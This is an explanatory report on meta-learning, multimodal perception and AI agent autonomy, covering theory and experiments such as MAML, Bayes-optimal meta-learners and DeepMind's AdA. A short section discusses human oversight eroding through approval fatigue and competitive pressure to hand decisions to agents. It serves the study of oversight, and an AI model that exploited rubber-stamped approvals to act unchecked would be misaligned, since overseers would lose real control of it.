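# How learning to learn and multimodal abilities affect the autonomy of AI systems

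## What learning to learn, multimodality and autonomy mean

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training a machine-learning system across many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. A multimodal system handles more than one kind of input or output, such as text together with images, sound or the movements of a robot arm. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human help. Each idea has its own research tradition, but they are all relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use one or more AI models to take actions in an environment such as a web browser or a warehouse. How much of a job an agent can do alone depends partly on whether it can learn a task it wasn't trained for, and partly on whether it can perceive what the job involves and act on it.

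Nearly all these models are neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

### The two loops of meta-learning

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with pictures of animals. A network trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs will be able to tell the two apart. Testing it on new photographs of cats and dogs shows whether it learned the difference or only memorised the training photographs, but not whether it could tell cats from horses, since it was never trained on horses.

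Suppose the pile holds many kinds of animal but only ten pictures of each, eight of them for training. Eight pictures are too few to train a network from scratch. But telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, such as finding the animal in the picture, making out its nose and ears, and following its silhouette. Each pair of animals can therefore serve as a small task, and training can aim at the skills these tasks share.

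Learning to learn involves two loops. The inner loop adapts the system to one task, such as telling cats from horses, using a handful of examples. Researchers then score the system on other pictures from the same task, because scoring it on the same pictures would reward memorising them, as an explainer in the newsletter Turing Post points out. The outer loop gathers these scores over many tasks and adjusts the inner loop's starting point so that the next round of adaptation goes better. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the inner loop "adaptation" and the outer loop "meta-training". For the final test, researchers hold back whole tasks, which here means pairs of animals that never came up in meta-training.

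The same scheme applies to systems that act. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the tasks may be games or mazes, and the system has to collect its own examples by trying things. The inner loop doesn't have to change the weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes networks with a running internal state, in which the outer loop adjusts the weights until the network's moment-to-moment activity amounts to a learning algorithm. This inner algorithm can work quite differently from the one that produced it, and it can keep learning after the developers freeze the weights, so the system's behaviour can still change.

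*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that researchers use the term "meta-learning" inconsistently, and defines the modern kind by an explicit goal at the outer level. By that standard, the most famous example, OpenAI's GPT-3, is a borderline case, because it was trained to predict text and not explicitly rewarded for learning quickly. It could still take up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, named this "in-context learning" and called it the inner loop of meta-learning. Turing Post separates the terms more strictly, treating in-context learning as a behaviour and meta-learning as a way of training. This distinction is useful because a model can show the behaviour whether or not anyone trained for it on purpose.

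### Three routes of adaptation

A deployed model can learn a new task through its current input, a change to its weights, or notes it keeps from one job to the next.

In-context learning is learning from the current input. For example, an accountant pastes in five old invoices with the correct expense codes, and the model codes a sixth. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that learning from examples is only one part of a much wider range of adaptation to context, which extends down to basic uses of language. In-context learning is fast and takes little compute, but the model loses what it picked up once the input is gone.

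Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A few updates on a small set of examples can be enough if the starting point is good, and the outer loop of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a well-known method, looks for such a starting point. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the inner loop as ordinary training by small weight changes and the outer loop as a way to make that training more effective. The changes last, but they are hard to inspect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it is hard to find or delete a given fact in the weights, and that each addition requires another round of training. The survey reports that most agents in use therefore keep what they learn outside the model, in stores that people can read.

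*Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent whose model stays frozen while it builds a library of "skill" files, each holding instructions and working code. When a task arrives, the agent picks a file, follows it, and has a judge mark the answer. After a failure, it looks for the skill most responsible, rewrites it, and tests the new version before keeping it. Compared with a static version of the same loop, this raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Skills transferred best when the library matched the way the test's subjects were divided. The judge in the algorithm compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, which ordinary work rarely provides, so the method is harder to apply to autonomous work.

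Using notes is a form of in-context learning, because the agent reads them back into its input. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) formally describes them as affecting behaviour through retrieval, without changing the model's weights. Notes also keep the lesson available after the task ends. A user can open a skill file and delete a bad instruction, but someone has to check the file to find it.

### What a system perceives and what it acts through

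A phone app that translates a photographed menu is multimodal in perception because it takes in an image and returns text. An assistant that fills in a website form by moving the cursor and clicking is multimodal in action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, mention an early version from Anthropic, which enabled its Claude 3.5 model to view screenshots, move a cursor and click. This ability lets an agent use, at least in principle, almost any software that a person can operate, rather than only programs that can be controlled in another way, such as by typed commands.

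An AI system can have multimodal abilities without being allowed to act on its own. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe their oil-field assistant at ExxonMobil, which reads engineering drawings and pump-monitoring charts but only gives advice and leaves the rest to the engineers.

Acting also has consequences that perception alone does not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes how far an agent's actions reach from who must approve them, and treats reversibility as a property of the action. A bank transfer, for example, is no easier to undo because a human approved it. So a new way of acting can make an agent more consequential even if the approval rules stay the same.

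### Autonomy as ability, goals and permission

People who call a system autonomous may mean that it can do a job unaided, that it sets or changes its own goals, or that people let it work without supervision. A system can rank high in one of these senses and low in another.

Published scales of AI autonomy measure different things, so two agents at level 4 on different scales could have very little in common. A table in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several of these scales. One measures permission, from "human approves action" to the AI acting first and telling the human afterwards. Another, from the evaluation group METR, measures ability, from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day. A third, from the software company LangChain, grades how much the developer leaves to the model in choosing steps and actions.

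Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find an older version of the split in political philosophy, between freedom from outside constraint and the capacity to pursue one's goals without assistance. They choose a definition close to the second, the capacity to act without external direction or control, and treat the complexity of a system's goals as a separate dimension. The definitions of an agent they collect differ on goals. The computer scientists Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 of a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge wrote in 1999 of systems that act to meet their "design objectives".

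The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 has a stricter definition than either. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes it, an autonomous system is one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention or oversight. An agent that spent a week working alone on an assigned programming job, and did only that job, would not meet this definition, though it would be a clear example of autonomy under most others.

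Learning quickly and handling more modalities most directly affect what an AI system can do. Determining whether they also change its goals or the freedom people give it requires separate evidence.

### Five levels of permitted freedom

The best-known recent scale for permission is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. To show that the level can vary independently, the essay keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

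| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | Full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Pausing the agent and requesting changes |
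| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops for logins, access keys and sign-off on consequential steps | Approving, refusing, supplying credentials |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Reading the activity log; an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's much older ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues add the argument that an agent's level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background all day.

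Zheng and colleagues build the same separation into company procedure, with one five-step scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but must still ask first. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it can be given, and a risk assessment determines how far below that level it will work. They keep two of their own systems one step below the highest level their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the important ones. The other is the oil-field assistant, where a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be removed from the well. They criticize Feng and colleagues for presenting the five roles without a method for assessing what an agent can do or what harm might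 follow from choosing a given level.

### Whether permission follows capability

Two examples from one cautious company show that capability and permission can be kept separate, but not that people generally will keep them separate. Several writers expect that they won't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that managers hand decisions to AI systems because refusing puts them at an immediate economic disadvantage, and that once AI has sped up business, only more AI can keep up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this reason weakens each time a more competitive machine replaces a person. Both works make predictions based on incentives rather than observations.

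Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a more immediate problem. When an agent keeps asking for approval, its user develops "approval fatigue" and stops reading what he or she approves. They connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that operators get less practice as the machine does more, and so are less prepared when something goes wrong. They cite a study in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent designed for level 4 can therefore operate at level 5 in practice, without anyone having decided to move it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

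A weaker claim about capability and autonomy is that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as capability advances. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, sets the five roles beside an earlier scheme that takes this view. Hardly anyone would dispute it, and Zheng and colleagues' ceiling implies it. People disagree about how long a gap will remain between what agents can do and what they are allowed to do. Anthropic says there is such a gap now and calls it a "deployment overhang", according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The design argument seems right about what developers can choose, but it gives little help in predicting what they will choose when a competitor has already dropped the approval step.

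### What would count as evidence

Suppose a new agent finishes more work alone than its predecessor, and its developers credit meta-training. The new agent probably also has a larger model, more training data and a better harness (the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions), and any of these could be the cause. Showing that learning to learn caused the improvement requires comparing two systems that differ in that ability and as little else as possible, on tasks that neither was trained on.

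Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) ran a comparison of this sort on language tasks in *MetaICL*. They meta-trained a pretrained language model to learn from examples in its input, using 142 datasets and seven ways of dividing them into training and target tasks. The meta-trained model beat in-context learning without meta-training. It also beat a model trained on many tasks in the ordinary way and tested without examples. This second comparison matters because seeing more tasks might otherwise explain the gain. The advantage was especially large when the target tasks came from a different domain than the training tasks. The tasks involved answering questions and classifying text, so the results bear on how a system adapts but do not test how it acts.

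The effect of a modality can be tested the same way, by running one agent on the same tasks with and without screenshots. Such comparisons also need strong baselines. Turing Post notes that in image classification from a few examples, a simple classifier on good pretrained features has outperformed more elaborate meta-learning methods on some benchmarks.

Success rates measure ability rather than autonomy. To test autonomy itself, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a task with no help. If it falls short of a set standard, a user on standby gives more and more assistance, beginning with simple approvals, until it succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. However, an agent can fail the first round either because it is unable to do the task or because its developers made it stop and ask for approval. Evaluators need a second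 run with the approval rule switched off to tell which. Testing an agent's goals requires a different design, with situations in which two possible aims would lead it to act differently. Testing permission requires observing whether the people in charge drop any checks once the agent has the new ability.

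## What theory predicts

Theorists can calculate exactly how much learning to learn and extra perception are worth to an idealised agent. The assumptions behind these results are also exact, which helps in judging where a real system will fall short.

### Learning a good starting point

MAML, the method that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly, repeats a single update. In condensed form, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, give it as:

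θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ))

In the formula, θ stands for all the network's weights, and the loss Lᵢ(θ) measures how badly the network does on task i with those weights. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the expected reward. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it lowers the loss, and α sets the size of that step. The expression in the outer brackets is therefore the network's weights after the inner loop, which is one step of practice on task i.

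The outer Lᵢ scores these adapted weights on fresh samples from the same task, and Σᵢ adds up the scores over a batch of tasks. The outer gradient shows how the total would change if the starting weights were different, and β sets how far to move them. Computing this gradient requires working out how each practice step would have changed with different starting weights, which Finn and colleagues describe as "a gradient through a gradient".

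A made-up example with a single weight shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Task A has the loss θ²/2, so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss (θ − 10)², so its best weight is 10. Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at about 6.7, which suits neither. MAML instead minimises the sum of the losses after one practice step on each task, here with α = 0.5. From any starting point, this step moves the weight to exactly 10 on task B but only halves its distance to 0 on task A. MAML therefore starts at 0, which is already the best weight for task A and is one step from the best weight for task B. From 6.7, one step on task A would only reach 3.3.

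In reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues let the agent make several attempts with the starting weights, take the inner step, and then make new attempts to score the result. The agent must therefore act in an unfamiliar setting before it has adapted to it, and something must supply the rewards. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026) point out in *From Trajectories to Instructions* that a few attempts give a noisy gradient and unstable adaptation, while many attempts consume a lot of resources. Their method keeps the outer loop but replaces the inner step with an adjustment computed from a written instruction, so it works only if someone can describe the task in advance.

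It is also unclear how much learning happens in the inner loop. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work which found that MAML succeeds mainly because tasks can reuse the same internal features, rather than because the network changes quickly. That finding led to a variant that adapts only the last layer. The formula is consistent with either explanation. It defines what training aims for but does not limit how badly the adapted network may do on a task unlike the ones in training.

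### Learning in memory

The other route keeps the weights fixed after training. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses networks that take in one observation at a time, update an internal memory, and produce a prediction or an action. During meta-training, the developers repeatedly draw a random task, run the network on it for a number of steps, and wipe the memory. They never tell the network which task it is facing.

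Suppose the network has to predict the next observation, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to what actually came next (formally, the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability). Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same past. They come from different tasks, and the tasks most likely to produce this past supply the most sequences. The network with the lowest average penalty is the one whose prediction matches the mixture of what follows:

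P(next | past) = Σᵢ P(i | past) × P(next | i, past)

Here P(i | past) is the probability of task i given everything seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, it is proportional to the task's frequency in training multiplied by the probability that the task would produce this past. The best possible network therefore behaves as if it treated every training task as a hypothesis and updated all their probabilities after each observation, although nobody programmed it to.

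For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the ideal forecast of the probability that the next toss lands heads, after h heads in t tosses, is (h + 1)/(t + 2). That is 1/2 before the first toss and 2/3 after a single head. The ideal forecaster has to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on such sequences and plotted its memory. The plot closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

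Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea more widely, on fourteen kinds of task simple enough for them to calculate the ideal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were "bandits", in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers trained ten networks on each kind of task, with 20 steps per sequence, and found that the networks behaved almost identically to the ideal Bayesian agent. Internally, the networks matched it less closely and seemed to store more than they needed, such as the order of the tosses.

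These results strongly support the theory where its conditions hold. As Mikulik and colleagues say, the network must be able to represent the ideal strategy, and training must find it. They chose tasks where both were plausible. No one can compute the ideal strategy for running a warehouse, so an agent doing that job can't be compared with it.

### Exploring without an instruction to explore

A forecaster of coin tosses only has to watch, but an agent must also decide what to find out, and may have to give up some reward to learn it.

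Suppose an agent faces four doors, one of which gives a reward of 1 each time the agent opens it, while the others give nothing. The agent opens one door per episode, or attempt at the task. The reward stays behind the same door for three episodes, after which it is hidden again and the agent's memory is wiped. An agent that guesses without memory picks the right door a quarter of the time, so its total reward over three episodes averages 0.75. An agent that learns rules out each door that fails and returns to the right door once it finds it. It is equally likely to find that door in the first, second or third episode, or not at all, which gives totals of 3, 2, 1 or 0 and an average of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5.

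Now suppose a fifth door always gives a reward of 0.3. An untried door gives only 0.25 on average, so an agent that maximized only the current episode's reward would take the safe door each time and get 0.9 over three episodes. Trying an unknown door first lowers the expected reward in that episode by 0.05, but what the agent learns raises its later rewards by more, and the best strategy still averages 1.5 in total. If training rewards the total over all three episodes, it favors exploring when that increases the total, without a separate bonus for curiosity. With a single episode, the same training would produce an agent that always takes the safe door.

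Ortega and colleagues conclude that such an agent solves the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows "by construction". They contrast it with an agent that learns by imitating experts who already know the answer. In the door example, an expert always opens the paying door and never the safe one. The imitator therefore gambles on an unknown door even when there is only one episode, where the safe door would earn more on average. It explores because it is uncertain what the expert would do, regardless of how many episodes remain.

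### Where the guarantee ends

Ortega and colleagues add that the exploration strategy is tailored to the training tasks. Their analysis assumes that the true task is one the system could have encountered in meta-training. If the network receives a combination of memory and input that did not occur in meta-training, or a sequence longer than those it was trained on, its response depends on how well it happens to generalise.

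In the door example, suppose an agent is trained with a prize that stays behind the same door from one episode to the next, then tested with one that moves after every episode to one of the other three doors. After a win, the agent returns to the only door that cannot have the prize. After a loss, it avoids the door it just opened, which now has the best chance (1/3), and picks another with a chance of 2/9. Over two episodes it averages about 0.42 prizes, less than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. If it wins at a door and then loses at the same door, the theory doesn't predict its third choice. That history never occurs in training, so training never favoured any particular response.

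An ideal learner of this kind also has no special response to unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls Bayes-optimal agents "ambiguity-neutral" because they act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were. It proposes changes to meta-training that make agents more cautious when they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes worked on basic decision problems. This matters for autonomy because an agent that cannot tell an unfamiliar job from a familiar one will not know when to ask for help.

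The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks, but the theory offers little guidance on how to do it. Ortega and colleagues ask what property a set of tasks must have to produce an agent with a given ability, and say they know of no adequate formal language for the question.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that meta-learning can arise without anyone planning it, when a network trains on one long stream of data. A network with limited memory must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before. The stretches of data between these returns then act like separate tasks. The argument predates GPT-3 but fits its in-context learning. They warn that when meta-learning arises unplanned, developers cannot easily control what the system learns to learn.

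### When extra perception can hurt

The basic result on perception long predates modern AI and comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who compared sources of information, which he called experiments. A source determines how likely a decision-maker is to receive each signal in each possible state of the world. One source is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce its signals from the other's by deleting detail or adding noise, without looking at the world again. For example, a black-and-white photograph is a garbling of a colour one.

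Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, related this to usefulness, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible signals. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states the theorem as follows: a source is a garbling of another exactly when every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the other, whatever the decision and prior beliefs. One direction is easy to see, because anyone with the colour photograph can ignore the colours and do as well as they would have with the black-and-white one. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) gives a version in which any strategy that uses the poorer source has a counterpart with the richer one that does at least as well in every state of the world, not only on average.

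The theorem applies when an agent that already reads text is given a camera, because deleting the pictures recovers the old input. It may not apply when pictures replace text, because it ranks two inputs only if one can be produced from the other. A screenshot of a web page shows the layout, while the page's code can contain links that are out of view, so it may not be possible to produce either one from the other.

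"At least as well" can mean no better. If the reward is always behind the same door, an agent that can tell the doors apart by position does just as well without seeing their colours. Paxton therefore goes too far in writing that an AI whose model of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions for any objective.

The larger problem is that the guarantee covers only a decision-maker that uses its information optimally. According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), more informative data can make other decision rules do worse. Such data spread beliefs out from middling probabilities towards more confident ones. On average, this never hurts an ideal decision-maker. But a flawed rule may do well when unsure and badly when confident, in which case the extra data move it towards the beliefs where it makes mistakes.

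If someone repaints the four doors at random before each episode but the prize stays in the same place, a blind learner goes by position and earns 1.5. A sighted agent that learned in training to choose only by colour wins a quarter of the time and earns 0.75, because the colours are unrelated to the prize. It would do better with its camera off, if it then went by position. An ideal agent would consider both that colour predicts the prize and that position does, and use the results of its choices to judge which is true. Whether a trained network does this depends on whether its training included both cases.

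Blackwell's theorem also assumes that processing extra signals uses no resources. Real models have limited room for input and limited training, and images use up some of both. So the theorem justifies expecting a gain from a new type of input only to the extent that the model has learned when to use it and when to ignore it.

### What handling many goals requires

The results so far concern one fixed goal, such as earning as much as possible from the doors. An autonomous agent may have to handle many goals in the same surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at handling many goals must have learned how its world works.

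"World model" is an ambiguous term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues use it specifically for a model that estimates, for each situation s, action a and possible next situation s′, the probability P that doing a in s leads to s′.

Their theorem needs several assumptions:

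- The world has finitely many situations and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change over time. From any situation the agent can eventually reach any other.
- The agent sees the situation completely and has no randomness in its choices.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

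Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The robot can press one button and then aim for at most k successes in the next 100 grasps, or press another and aim for more than k. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it chooses "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. The switch comes at around k = 70, so an observer can infer the gripper's success rate from the robot's choices, even if the robot cannot report it.

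The error shrinks as the agent becomes capable of longer goals. For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent that matches the ideal, the error is at most about 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.007 at n = 10,001. For an agent with only half the ideal success rate, the error is still at most 0.1 at n = 101. A second theorem shows that an agent that handles only goals for the next step need not have learned these probabilities at all. An imperfect agent can also do well without having accurately learned the probabilities of rare events.

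Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it was more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals.

The theorem's proof shows that an agent competent at only a small set of simple goals must already have a model that could in principle be used to plan for any other goal in the same world. The agent's choices contain this information, but the proof does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to changes in the world is harder than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one because it takes more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. For example, a robot can work well around a motor whose warning lamp always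 lights up when it overheats, without having learned which of the two causes the other. If someone disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know that overheating causes the light, because the motor can now overheat while the lamp stays dark.

Learning to learn also matters when an agent enters an unfamiliar world, because it doesn't yet have a model of that world and must build one from experience. Richens and colleagues expect such learning to be necessary wherever an agent can't have an accurate model beforehand, and note that it can go no faster than the agent can interact with the world.

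The theorem doesn't measure how much an extra sense would help an agent finish a task, although poor senses should make it harder for an agent to learn how its world works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their situation, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any two situations apart, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be ideal without having learned the underlying world. The extension may also fail if the agent has to be quick, because the proof lets it wander at random without a time limit.

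### Sight and learning together

The example of the four doors can show what each ability adds. Each door now has a different colour. A blind agent can tell the doors apart by position but can't see their colours. "Learning" means remembering what happened in earlier episodes of the same task. The figures are illustrative and give average earnings over three episodes for an agent that makes the best use of its abilities.

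| What decides which door pays | Neither ability | Learning only | Sight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paying door stays put | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Doors are shuffled each episode; one colour pays for all three episodes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Doors are shuffled each episode; red pays in every task | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |

In the middle row, neither ability helps on its own. An agent that can learn but not see remembers which position gave a reward, but the shuffle makes that memory useless. An agent that can see but has no memory cannot tell which of the four colours gives the reward. With both abilities, the agent can rule out colours as it earlier ruled out positions, and its reward doubles. In the last row, memory adds nothing because training has already stored the answer in the weights.

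This affects how to read experiments that remove one ability at a time. In the middle row, removing either sight or memory from the full agent lowers what it earns by 0.75. Summing the two losses would credit the abilities with 1.5, but together they add only 0.75 to what guessing earns. Giving a bare agent just one of the abilities would have no effect. An experiment therefore has to test all four combinations of sight and memory to show that the gain depends on having both.

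The middle row also shows how the combination affects autonomy in the sense of ability. A sighted agent without memory could earn the full 3 if a person told it the rewarded colour before each episode. The learner earns 1.5 without help because it discovers part of that information itself.

In every cell of the table, the goal is to open the door with the reward. The sighted learner may head for red doors in one task and blue doors in the next because its information has changed, but an observer might mistake this for a change in its preferences. The mathematics assumes this goal, so it leaves open whether training could produce a system with an inner goal of its own.

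## Training experiments on learning to learn

Researchers can measure what learning to learn adds by training one agent to improve over repeated attempts and another only to succeed, then giving both a task that neither has seen. They have run versions of this experiment since 2016, first on small recurrent networks and more recently on language models. The agent trained to adapt usually does better by the last attempt, though it sometimes does worse on the first. Its advantage often shrinks when the new task is less like the training tasks.

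### The first agents trained to adapt

In 2016, Duan and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, published nearly the same method. Both groups used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many tasks. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, and theirs kept this state between episodes of the same task. The network also received its own past rewards as input. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, credit the two groups with showing that such a network can learn in its memory, as the previous section described. The name RL² refers to slow learning in the weights producing fast learning in the memory.

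For Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues (2022) recorded an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as it improved at its tasks, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate it. Because the records show an agent improving, a network that continues them well has to improve too. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, note that such a network can learn from fewer attempts than the algorithm it imitates. The drawback is that the method requires an algorithm that can already learn the training tasks.

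Success in simple settings did not carry over easily to richer ones. On Alchemy, a benchmark from 2021, a meta-trained agent with a small transformer did only slightly better than a random strategy, according to Bauer and colleagues.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer and colleagues observe that meta-reinforcement learning had had limited success where rewards are rare and tasks are many and varied. They built AdA, an agent with a large transformer as its memory, for such a setting. Each task takes place in a 3-D world with its own terrain, a few coloured objects, and a goal such as holding a black cube. Rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent must discover it by experiment. Goals and rules combine into more than 10⁴⁰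 possible tasks, from which a program drew a training pool of 25 billion. AdA sees the world in first person and earns reward only while the goal is met.

Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task.

In a task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA must hold a black cube, but the world contains none at first. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients if the agent combines the wrong pair. With only one or two attempts, AdA tries combinations and may get stuck. With more attempts, it collects the correct objects by a shorter path each time, and after eight it does nearly as well as a version that Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned on the test tasks.

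Bauer and colleagues also tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80 per cent of them. The largest gain came from the second attempt, but AdA was still improving at 13 attempts, more than twice the number it had in training. On the first attempt, it matched an agent trained on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not lowered its first score. They compared the two agents only on the first attempt, so it is unclear how much the other agent would have improved with more attempts.

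The researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand to compare AdA with people. Over repeated attempts, AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as that of the human players. The players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is better evidence than the scores themselves. Only people or only AdA could solve a few of the tasks. People could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not; this situation almost never arises in its training worlds. AdA solved a task that the people failed, probably because the task needed intricate control.

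Bauer and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A plain recurrent network in place of the transformer | The agent failed to adapt; adding attention, which lets a network look back at selected past moments, recovered most of the loss |
| Training tasks picked at random, instead of those at the edge of the agent's ability | Much lower scores on first and later attempts |
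| A pool of 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion | Lower scores, with a bigger drop for the larger model |
| Transformers of 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger models scored higher, especially after several attempts |
| Shorter or longer memory | Longer memory helped, again mostly after several attempts |
| No early imitation of a smaller trained agent | The 265-million-weight model did worse than one of 23 million |

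They ran each comparison from a single random starting point, because results had varied little between runs. Ortega and colleagues left open what a set of tasks needs to produce an adaptable agent. The table shows that in these experiments, the tasks had to be varied and their difficulty had to match the agent's current ability. Making a model bigger may not be enough to produce an adaptable agent, since the largest model did poorly without a smaller one to guide it.

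The results also matched the theory's prediction about unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts, while agents trained on up to 24 kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. A longer memory made no difference without the extra training attempts, because the agents had never learned to use it.

### A language model that learns but does not explore

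AdA had to learn everything from its own actions, including what a wall is. Language models start with a lot of general knowledge, so Rentschler and Roberts asked whether reinforcement learning could turn one into a fast learner. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The model received a list of past positions, moves and rewards, but not the map, and learned to estimate the future reward from each possible move. The training data came from a conventional algorithm playing 250 versions of the game.

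On 50 new maps, the player reached the goal in about 10 per cent of early episodes and about ten times as often in later ones. It improved less on maps larger than any in training. When the researchers swapped the map without warning after 30 episodes, performance fell and then recovered almost to its previous level. In five out of five trials, the model also combined two past routes that crossed, following one to the crossing and then the other to the goal.

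The tenfold rise overstates what the model learned. Rentschler and Roberts found that the model performed poorly when it chose all its own moves, so they made every move random at first and increased the model's control during the first 20 episodes. The low early score therefore mostly reflects random play. They also give no results for Llama without the extra training, and it might have improved somewhat even then.

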